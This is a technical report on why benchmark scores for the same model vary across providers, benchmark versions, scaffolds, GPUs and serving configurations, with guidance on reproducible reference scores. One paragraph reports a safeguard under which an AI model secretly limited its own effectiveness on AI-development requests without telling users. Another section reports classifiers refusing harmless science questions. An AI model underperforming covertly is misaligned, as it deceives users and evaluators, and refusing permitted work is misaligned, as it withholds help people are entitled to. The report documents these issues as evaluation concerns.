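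Low token limits cause errors that look like lost ability, even when the model's weights are fine. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and several providers allow less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek measured its V4.1 Flash model with a limit of at least 256,000 tokens. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running that model with the vLLM serving software, warns that under the default settings a small limit can leave the reply empty, because the model uses all its tokens on reasoning before it answers.

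The set of questions can change as well. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, because it had trouble running the rest. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. Benchmark publishers also correct faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks. If a leaderboard merged them without saying so, some old scores would be useless as references.

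The same model can score very differently on different versions of a benchmark. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the first release of V4.1 Flash at 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 30.0 on version 3.0 and 31.2 on version 4.0, all with the same weights. Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. For ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, DeepSeek reports Pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question on each attempt would score 30% on single attempts and 83% on Pass@5 (1 − 0.7⁵).

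Composite scores are even less stable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index at launch in June 2026. A week later, the model's score was 60 on version 4.1 of the index. On version 4.3, it was 50, according to a company post archived by The Code. Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the component tests and changed the harness for another. Its methodology page now describes version 5.0.1. Anyone comparing an endpoint's score on version 4.3 with the launch score would see a drop of about 15 points even if the model hadn't changed.

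### Scaffolds and connections

Agentic benchmarks leave far more choices to the tester, including the scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more than many model substitutions would. Changing the scaffold affects weaker models most, so it could move a cheap substitute's score more than the genuine model's.

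Developers can legitimately use elaborate scaffolds to find out the most a model can do. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for this purpose, and a standard minimal scaffold for comparing models. The minimal scaffold suits an identity check better, because the check is a comparison and the next tester can reproduce the setup more easily. For its October 2026 results, DeepSeek used Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of the minimal mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark.

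Scores can also depend on the API format the harness uses. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so a harness that uses it can reach nearly all of them, but some models perform worse through it. OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified through its newer Responses format, and the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. If these self-reported figures are right, a tester using Chat Completions could get a score well below the developer's published one, even on the developer's own servers.

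### One model at fifteen providers

Leaderboards often test open models on other companies' servers, so a published score can reflect a provider's faults. To measure how large this effect can be, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, a Qwen3 model and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond, averaging four passes and changing only the provider. Every model's score varied by provider.

GLM-4.6's scores varied the most. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers, on which Together and Fireworks reached about 80% while Mancer and AtlasCloud stayed below 40%. Four passes through the benchmark give 792 answers and a standard error of about 1.4 points at 80% accuracy, so chance does not explain a gap of 40 points.

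The gap isn't evidence of different weights, because failed replies alone can produce scores this low. Mancer and AtlasCloud were among the providers that returned empty or cut-off replies, and Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit. Epoch AI marked failed requests as wrong, so a model that gets 80% of its completed answers right would score 40% if half its answers never arrived. Substitution remains possible, since Epoch AI didn't check which weights the providers were running.

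Fireworks was one of the best providers when Epoch AI used its API directly, but through OpenRouter it produced rate-limit errors and truncated replies. The route to a provider is therefore part of the configuration. Amazon's Bedrock service also did not correctly receive OpenRouter's setting for reasoning effort (how long the model should think), and gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels. A tester who sees identical scores at "low" and "high" should suspect a lost setting before a substituted model.

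Evaluators can separate missing replies from wrong ones by reporting the failure rate and the score on completed answers alongside the overall score. The score on completed answers is biased toward easy questions, because models write more on hard questions and longer replies tend to run out of tokens. The fairest comparison uses the reference copy's results on exactly the questions that the endpoint completed.

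Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Providers often serve new models with bugs that they fix over the following weeks, and Moonshot built its Kimi verifier to catch this kind of fault. But leaderboard maintainers want scores as soon as a model comes out, so the first independent scores for an open model are the most likely to be affected by a provider's faults.

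Epoch AI normally clears all errors before it reports a score on its own leaderboard. It also says that evaluators of open models have to try different providers to see if they can replicate known scores. This is a sensible way to find a working server, but it makes agreement between published and independent scores less informative, because an evaluator who keeps looking until a provider matches the developer's score will rarely publish a score that contradicts it.

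### When one name covers several sets of weights

A published score is a valid reference only if it was measured on the weights the customer is supposed to get. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, but the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the weights that Meta had released, they ranked 32nd. Anyone who used the advertised rank as the reference would have wrongly suspected that a provider serving the released weights had altered or replaced them.

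Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving the company, that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun didn't run the Llama team, but he was better placed to know than most outsiders. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond score of 67 is only one standard error below the published 69.8, so it can't be used to tell which account is right.

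Developers also replace a model openly and keep the name. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash, and customers who requested "deepseek-flash" began to get the new version without changing their software. Its score rose from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. These scores deviate from a September reference by about 11 and 6 points, but a one-sided test for drops would have missed both deviations because they are increases.

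The October update also left the name "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" referring to two sets of weights. According to vLLM, the October release has the same architecture, tokenizer and prompt format as the original, and "only the weights change". DeepSeek published the new weights under a name ending in "1017" and left the September weights at the old address. Anyone who downloads "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" to make a trusted copy therefore gets the old model, while DeepSeek's API serves the new one. The guide recommends the September weights for reproducing earlier results.

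DeepSeek has often changed the model behind an existing API name. In May 2025, it replaced the model behind "deepseek-reasoner", which raised the score from 71.5 to 81.0 on GPQA and from 70.0 to 87.5 on AIME 2025. Epoch AI had reproduced the earlier GPQA score to within 0.2 points, so that score was an accurate reference for the old weights but 9.5 points too low for the new ones. In September 2025, DeepSeek changed the model behind "deepseek-chat" twice in eight days.

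An announcement can also go out of date. DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that it would send all requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash from the 14th. According to the change log, the company then decided to keep V4 Pro running because of user demand. A tester who had read only the announcement would have used V4.1 Flash's score as the reference for V4 Pro. The older names "deepseek-v4-flash" and "deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp" do lead to V4.1 Flash temporarily, for compatibility.

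### Scores "with fallback"

Some scores published in 2026 combine the work of two models. Claude Fable 5 and several of Anthropic's later models have safety classifiers, separate programs that can stop requests on topics such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers get a refusal by default but can choose to have the same request retried on another Claude model. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the retry, not a problem such as an overloaded server. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, and the usage record lists each attempt.

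Model switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the user sees a notice and a label on the answer after a switch. The replacement model depends on the subject. Biology questions flagged in Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, while flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity may go to Opus 4.8.

Harmless science questions can trigger the classifiers, which greatly affects scores on some benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5 from the testing company Vals AI. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference, 37.6 points, is roughly the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. About 40% of the correct answers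 in the higher score therefore came from Opus 4.8, the older model.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company chose the fallback because the API refused so many questions on biology and cybersecurity. The company's overall index was nearly the same with fallback (75.14%) as without it (74.92%). Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Fallback can therefore have little effect on an average over many benchmarks even when it strongly affects the score on one of them.

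Fallback also affected the next model's score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback and 79.03% if tasks that used it count as failures. Fallback occurred in 23 of 267 tasks, and the two percentages imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

Inspect, the harness published by UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), has an option that names the fallback models, and this setting can determine which kind of score a tester gets. If the published score used the option and the tester leaves it off, the tester's GPQA Diamond score at Anthropic's own endpoint could be nearly 40 points too low.

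The remedy is to record the model named in each reply and compare only the questions that the requested model answered. Multi-turn tests need extra care because, after a fallback, Anthropic's API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. The provider supplies these names and could falsify them, so they explain a deviation only if the provider is honest.

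Willison reported that, under the first version of one Anthropic safeguard, Fable 5 was to recognise requests about developing advanced language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. The policy was in the model's system card, a long technical document. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, turned the safeguard into a visible fallback, and recorded the change in a revised system card. The original version could have caused a real drop in the genuine model's performance on a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, with nothing in the replies to explain it.

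### What a usable reference needs

To stand in for a fresh measurement, a published score needs enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- the exact weights, identified by a dated version or, for open models, by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files);
- the harness and its version, with the full prompts, any worked examples, the rule for reading answers and the scaffold;
- the sampling parameters, reasoning effort and token limit, all as numbers;
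- the questions included, the number of attempts at each, and the treatment of errors, refusals and fallbacks;
- the raw reply and mark for every question.

Few published scores come with all of this. Stanford CRFM publishes every prompt and prediction behind its MMLU results, and Epoch AI stores the prompt, reply and score for each question it runs. But Epoch AI uses each API's default temperature, which the provider could change. When it described its methods, it planned to tie each run to an exact version of its code but had not yet done so.

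The raw replies are the most valuable item on the list. The tester can use them for a paired comparison, which an average score does not allow, and can mark them again with the same rule for extracting answers that was used for the endpoint. They also show whether a low score came from wrong answers or empty ones.

When the weights are public, a fresh run on a trusted copy makes h₀ equal to h, so only differences in serving configuration remain in the reproduction error. The harness doesn't have to reproduce the official score, so EleutherAI's 48.8 for LLaMA-65B would have been a good reference for an endpoint tested with the same code. But a poor harness makes the check less sensitive. EleutherAI's harness narrowed the gap between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B from 5.2 points to 3.1, so distinguishing them would have taken about three times as many questions.

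Running a copy can be expensive. The files of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash take up about 511 gigabytes, and according to the vLLM guide, running the model requires at least 614 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means a server with four or eight of the largest chips. Settings with the same name can also have different values. "High" reasoning effort means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's API but 50 in vLLM, so a tester who selects "high" on both is comparing different amounts of reasoning. The tester can avoid this by sending the number instead of the word.

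A tester who can't afford the hardware can use the developer's own API as the reference, as Epoch AI suggests, if the API still serves the same version. Epoch AI adds that evaluators may not want to send private questions to developers' APIs, which often have weaker data-security guarantees than other providers. If the weights are secret, the tester can compare new results with their own earlier run to detect a later change, but this can't establish that the model was genuine during that earlier run.

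## Hardware and arithmetic differences

Two servers running the same weights with the same prompt and settings can produce different answers, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. These rounding differences often change the text a great deal but usually change benchmark scores much less.

### Rounding and the order of addition

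Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

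BF16, the 16-bit format in which many language models run, is slightly less precise than this example. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. FP32 uses 32 bits, and its errors are about 65,000 times smaller than those of BF16.

Each token requires a huge number of additions, which a program called a kernel divides among the many cores of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes requests in batches. The kernel can give each core whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel then splits each sum into pieces and combines the partial results at the end. The batch size depends on other customers' traffic, so their requests affect the rounding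 in everyone's answers.

Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab cites this to dispute the common explanation that answers vary because the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would normally give the same answers twice, but a customer can't control the other requests the server receives.

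The chip also matters. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's software selects different kernels for different GPUs. The tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, also round differently from one chip generation to the next, in ways Nvidia does not officially document.

### How one token changes a long answer

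Most rounding errors have no effect because one token is much more probable than the rest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same model in BF16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answers differed from there on.

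Temperature 0 removes the random draw but not the rounding, and it can make the effect of rounding more visible. At temperature 1, both runs would have picked "know" about half the time, but at temperature 0 a small change in probability reverses the choice.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a benchmark question about his birthplace would probably accept either.

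Longer answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. Cooper and colleagues measure the gap between the top two tokens as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The share of tokens with a gap smaller than x is roughly ρx for small x, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. In BF16, switching GPUs shifts the gap by a median of 0.063. Only a shift in the right direction can reverse the order, so with ρ = 0.1 the chance of a swap at each token is about

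p = ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315.

If p is the chance that two answers diverge at any given token, the chance that they diverge within L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 27% for 100 tokens and 96% for 1,000. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering will almost certainly produce different text on another GPU.

Their measurements broadly agree with this. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, using four benchmarks at temperature 0. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on a single GPU, changes in the batch altered 6% to 25% of answers in most of the tests. Different text at temperature 0 is therefore very weak evidence of different weights.

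Some apparent hardware effects have other causes. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a round of tests ran over two calendar days, the change in date produced up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs where there would otherwise have been none. Cooper and colleagues held the date constant for their measurements.

### Making the answers repeatable

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, it might always divide a sum of 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, even if smaller blocks would use more cores. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical.

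Batch-invariant kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. On one GPU, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26, though Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, adopted the same approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow every request, even if few customers need repeatable answers. Their system generates text with fast ordinary kernels. When a request needs a repeatable answer, the system also checks the text regularly against a fixed calculation and redoes the parts that differ.

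Neither method makes different GPUs produce the same output. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion weights on a batch-invariant server, first on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and then on an RTX PRO 6000. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, although the two GPUs share an architecture.

Higher-precision arithmetic makes a model's answers more consistent across GPUs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 but doing the arithmetic in FP32. Cooper and colleagues found that this reduced divergence between GPUs to at most 0.51% of questions. Higher precision can't guarantee agreement, because reducing the rounding error tenfold only makes swaps in the top-ranked token about ten times rarer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests a method that needs less computation, using FP32 only for the model's last layer and only at near-ties. This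 made answers from different numerical formats match more often on all three GPUs in the comparison, but the improvement for the small model TinyLlama ranged from 12 to 22 percentage points depending on the GPU.

Cooper and colleagues go further and fix the order of addition in the model's main matrix multiplications on every GPU. With this change, only one question differed in all their tests, but the method can't use the tensor cores, which are the H100's main advantage. Customers can use any of these methods only if the provider offers them.

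### Measured effects on accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran the benchmark once per model on each configuration, at temperature 0. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores in percentage points. The first two models are reasoning models.

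| Benchmark and precision | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 1.30 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |

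The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 is high mostly because the benchmark has only 30 problems. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem and answered independently at random on each configuration, its scores would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, none of the standard deviations exceeds 1.6 points. Changing the hardware at temperature 0 is therefore roughly like drawing a new random answer to each question, which need not make the model better or worse on average.

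Averaging over more runs reduces this variation. At temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the first model's average AIME score across six configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per average and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision. But the FP32 averages also had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, so ordinary sampling noise is probably a large part of the variation.

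The best evidence on larger models and other manufacturers' chips comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which measures how accurately models answer questions about documents in their prompts. Roig ran several models on both Nvidia H200 and AMD MI300X chips, eight times per setting. At temperature 0, the overall accuracy of seven models differed between the two chips by 0.24 to 0.94 points, with a mean of 0.58. Five of the seven scored higher on the AMD chips. DeepSeek V3.1 had a larger gap, probably because the servers ran different software versions. A smaller comparison at temperature 1, which included Intel's Gaudi3, found differences of up to 1.45 points.

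If scores from honest deployments were normally distributed, a mean difference of 0.58 points between pairs would imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. That is a reasonable first estimate of τ for a change of chip on a large test like this one, and it already includes some run-to-run noise. A provider that blames a 5-point drop on its choice of chips therefore needs to supply evidence. The estimate may be too low for other benchmarks, especially those that require long reasoning.

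Specific measures can vary more than overall accuracy. Roig also counted how often models invented answers to questions whose answers were not in the documents. For Qwen3-235B, the rate differed by 2.58 points between the two manufacturers' chips, but also by 2.38 points between two H200 servers. Roig therefore treats the differences as run-to-run noise. This is plausible, although six of the seven closely matched models invented fewer answers on the AMD chips.

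Accuracy can barely change even when a model's wording changes often. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, most calls produced different tokens on the two GPUs, but no configuration's accuracy differed by more than 1 point. Only 2 of the 54 confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero, about as many as expected by chance at the usual 95% level.

### Random scatter and systematic shifts

Rounding errors that help on some questions and hurt on others cancel out over enough answers, but a shift in the expected score caused by a particular chip, kernel or software version remains.

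At temperature 0, a chance difference between serving frameworks is easy to mistake for a real shift, because repeated runs can give identical scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* ran each model 12 times at this setting with each framework, on one H100 with a batch size of 1. Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% on GPQA Diamond with Hugging Face's transformers and 38.89% with llama.cpp, and each score was the same in all 12 runs. The 3-point gap is only 6 questions out of 198, and rerunning the model doesn't show whether it is due to chance, because the same rounding errors recur. If exactly one of the two frameworks was right on each of 20 questions, chance alone would produce a split of 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time.

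Default settings, not arithmetic, caused the largest gaps in that experiment. Individual numerical optimisations changed GPQA Diamond scores by up to about 3.5 points, but none consistently raised or lowered scores across models and benchmarks. A tester can average out these effects by adding questions or by sampling at a temperature above 0. Repeating the same questions at temperature 0 on the same configuration does little to reduce them.

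The larger gap for DeepSeek V3.1 in Roig's results was probably a systematic shift. The model was 2 to 3 points more accurate on the H200 servers than on the AMD servers. On the AMD servers, it invented answers to 14.38% of the unanswerable questions at all three temperatures (0, 0.4 and 0.7). On the H200 servers, the rate rose from 6.35% to 8.43%. Roig suspects the software, because the two groups of servers ran versions of vLLM about two months apart. The anomaly appeared with documents totalling about 32,000 tokens but not with 128,000, so a correction measured on one test might not apply to another.

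A tester can distinguish random scatter from a systematic shift by running a trusted copy on both configurations at a temperature above 0 and collecting more answers. Quadrupling the number of answers should halve the scatter, while a systematic shift stays about the same size.

### Memory, time and load in agent benchmarks

In an agent benchmark, the model runs on the provider's servers, but its commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how those limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that the model solves by typing commands. Anthropic kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from the benchmark's recommended allotment as a strict maximum to no limit. Removing the limit raised the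 score by 6 points.

Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were helping the model solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. A memory limit can therefore change the scores of a genuine model and its substitute, and also the gap between them.

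The effect of memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, and Anthropic reports no significance test for that difference. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and the same.

Agent scores also vary when the resources stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two single-run scores would have to differ by more than 4.2 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

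When a benchmark has time limits, a slow server can lower the score even if the weights are correct, because the agent may run out of time on tasks it could have solved. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect formally. It suggests running tests at several times and on several days. This averages out temporary congestion, but an endpoint that is always slow will still score lower.

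Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the token limit.

For an identity check, the tester usually controls the containers and can give the reference copy and the endpoint the same resources. Alternating between the two exposes both to similar conditions on the tester's side. The tester can't control the endpoint's speed, so it helps to record how long each task takes and to rerun any task that times out, using a longer limit for both the reference copy and the endpoint.

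## Configuration faults at honest providers

A provider can run the right weights on suitable hardware and still score badly because the software around the model is misconfigured. A configuration fault usually lowers scores, sometimes by tens of points, whereas rounding differences mostly raise some scores and lower others. Providers also introduce and fix faults when they update their software. The same open model can therefore behave differently depending on where and when a customer calls it, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) observes.

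### Sampling parameters and reasoning effort

The simplest fault is a wrong sampling parameter. Wrong parameters caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users reported after the release of K2 Thinking, though its developer, Moonshot, gives no exact share. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own API. It also made the API check that customers' software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to the model.

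The correct sampling settings can depend on the model's mode. For Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA lists a recommended temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering and 0.6 when it answers directly, so a harness that always uses 1.0 is wrong for direct answers. Providers also differ in how they handle customers' own settings. *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks' account of launching K2.5, explains that Moonshot returns an error when a customer's value conflicts with its defaults, while Fireworks lets customers override them.

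Sampling parameters matter less on tests with short answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* varied them for four models on BBQ (questions about social bias) and HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a passage). None of the eight combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant change in accuracy. Competition mathematics is probably more sensitive, because long reasoning has more places where a badly chosen token can cause an error.

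Reasoning effort has a larger effect on such problems. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at several providers with the effort set to "high". The table shows the median AIME 2025 score over 32 runs, in percent, as reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025).

| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
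| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

A single problem is worth 3.3 points, so Amazon's decline could easily be chance, but Azure's 13-point shortfall was too large to be chance. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. After Azure updated the software, its score rose to match the leaders' scores.

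CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, so its low score reflects a disclosed change to the weights. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score. The effort setting may have been lost, a fault Epoch AI found when it used Amazon's service through OpenRouter.

### Moonshot's tool-call test

Agents depend on tool calls, which are structured messages that a model outputs to trigger an action such as a web search. The provider's software has to describe the available tools in the prompt, recognise a tool call in the model's output and convert it into a form that the customer's program can use. If only the conversion fails, scores on agentic benchmarks fall while scores on science questions stay the same.

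Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, released in 2025, sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. The first version counted the replies that ended normally, the replies that ended in a tool call and the tool calls that were valid. It then converted the Euclidean distance between the provider's counts and Moonshot's into a similarity score.

Scores varied widely between providers. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an automatically generated summary of the project, lists 99.26% for Moonshot's own faster "Turbo" endpoint, 92.87% for Novita, 89.39% for Groq, 88.83% for Fireworks, 70.49% for Nebius, 49.12% for Chutes and 48.93% for AtlasCloud. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, cites 61% to 72% for some vendors, presumably from a different round of tests.

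Total counts are a crude basis for comparison because they don't show whether the provider called tools on the same requests as the official API. A later version compares the decisions request by request. Let TP be the number of requests on which both made a tool call, FP the number on which only the provider did, and FN the number on which only the official API did. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of the provider's calls that match an official call. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of official calls that the provider also made. Trigger similarity is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score:

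F1 = 2 × TP/(2 × TP + FP + FN).

In one round, Moonshot's API made a tool call on 1,286 of the 4,000 requests. A provider that called tools on 1,286 requests chosen at random would match that total, but its expected precision and recall would both be 32%, so its F1 score would be about 0.32.

The other main measure is schema accuracy, the share of a provider's tool calls that match the tool's schema. A schema describes the arguments a tool accepts. A call fails the check if it omits a required argument or supplies text where the schema requires a list.

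A model that picks tokens at random won't always make the same decision twice, so an F1 score of 1 is not a realistic target. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test with 2,000 requests for K2 Thinking, gives 0.73 as Moonshot's rough threshold for an acceptable provider. At that threshold, if a provider and the official API each make 1,000 tool calls, 270 of the provider's calls have no official counterpart. Another model that is good at using tools might also reach the threshold.

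### Tracing a low score to its cause

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test on a copy of Kimi K2 served with vLLM and got a result that looked like a much weaker model's. The engineer found three faults in how the software handled prompts and tool calls. Fixing them more than quadrupled the number of valid calls without changing the weights.

| | Moonshot's API | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
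|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Trigger similarity (F1) | Reference | At most 32% | 83.6% |

The 32% is an upper limit that assumes all 248 attempts matched official calls. (The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, while its table gives 1,007.)

The first fault was in the chat template, which should end each prompt with markers that open the assistant's turn. vLLM has to request these markers with the option "add_generation_prompt". For security, vLLM passes only the options that a template function names explicitly, but Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore silently dropped the option, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user. The engineer found the fault by building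 the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level endpoint, which fixed most of the failures. A missing turn marker can lower the score on any benchmark that uses the chat format, including ones without tools.

The second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. If the message accompanying the call was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and Kimi's template inserted the list's code into the prompt. Single-question benchmarks would not trigger this fault.

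The third fault was in the parser, the code that recognises tool calls in the model's output. In Kimi K2's format, each call has a label such as "functions.search:2". If a conversation contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied their format. The parser couldn't read the shorter form and discarded the whole call, even though the rest of it was valid. Moonshot's own API avoids this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

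After the fixes, 318 calls were still invalid. In some of them, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can choose when it names a tool. Part of the official API's perfect schema accuracy is therefore due to Moonshot's software, and a provider with the same weights but no Enforcer will score lower. A similar component could also raise a substitute model's score, so schema accuracy is weak evidence about which weights are running.

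Schema accuracy also fell from 88% to 76% while the service improved greatly. Schema accuracy measures only the calls the model attempts, and the broken version attempted few. A tester who looked only at this metric would have preferred the broken version.

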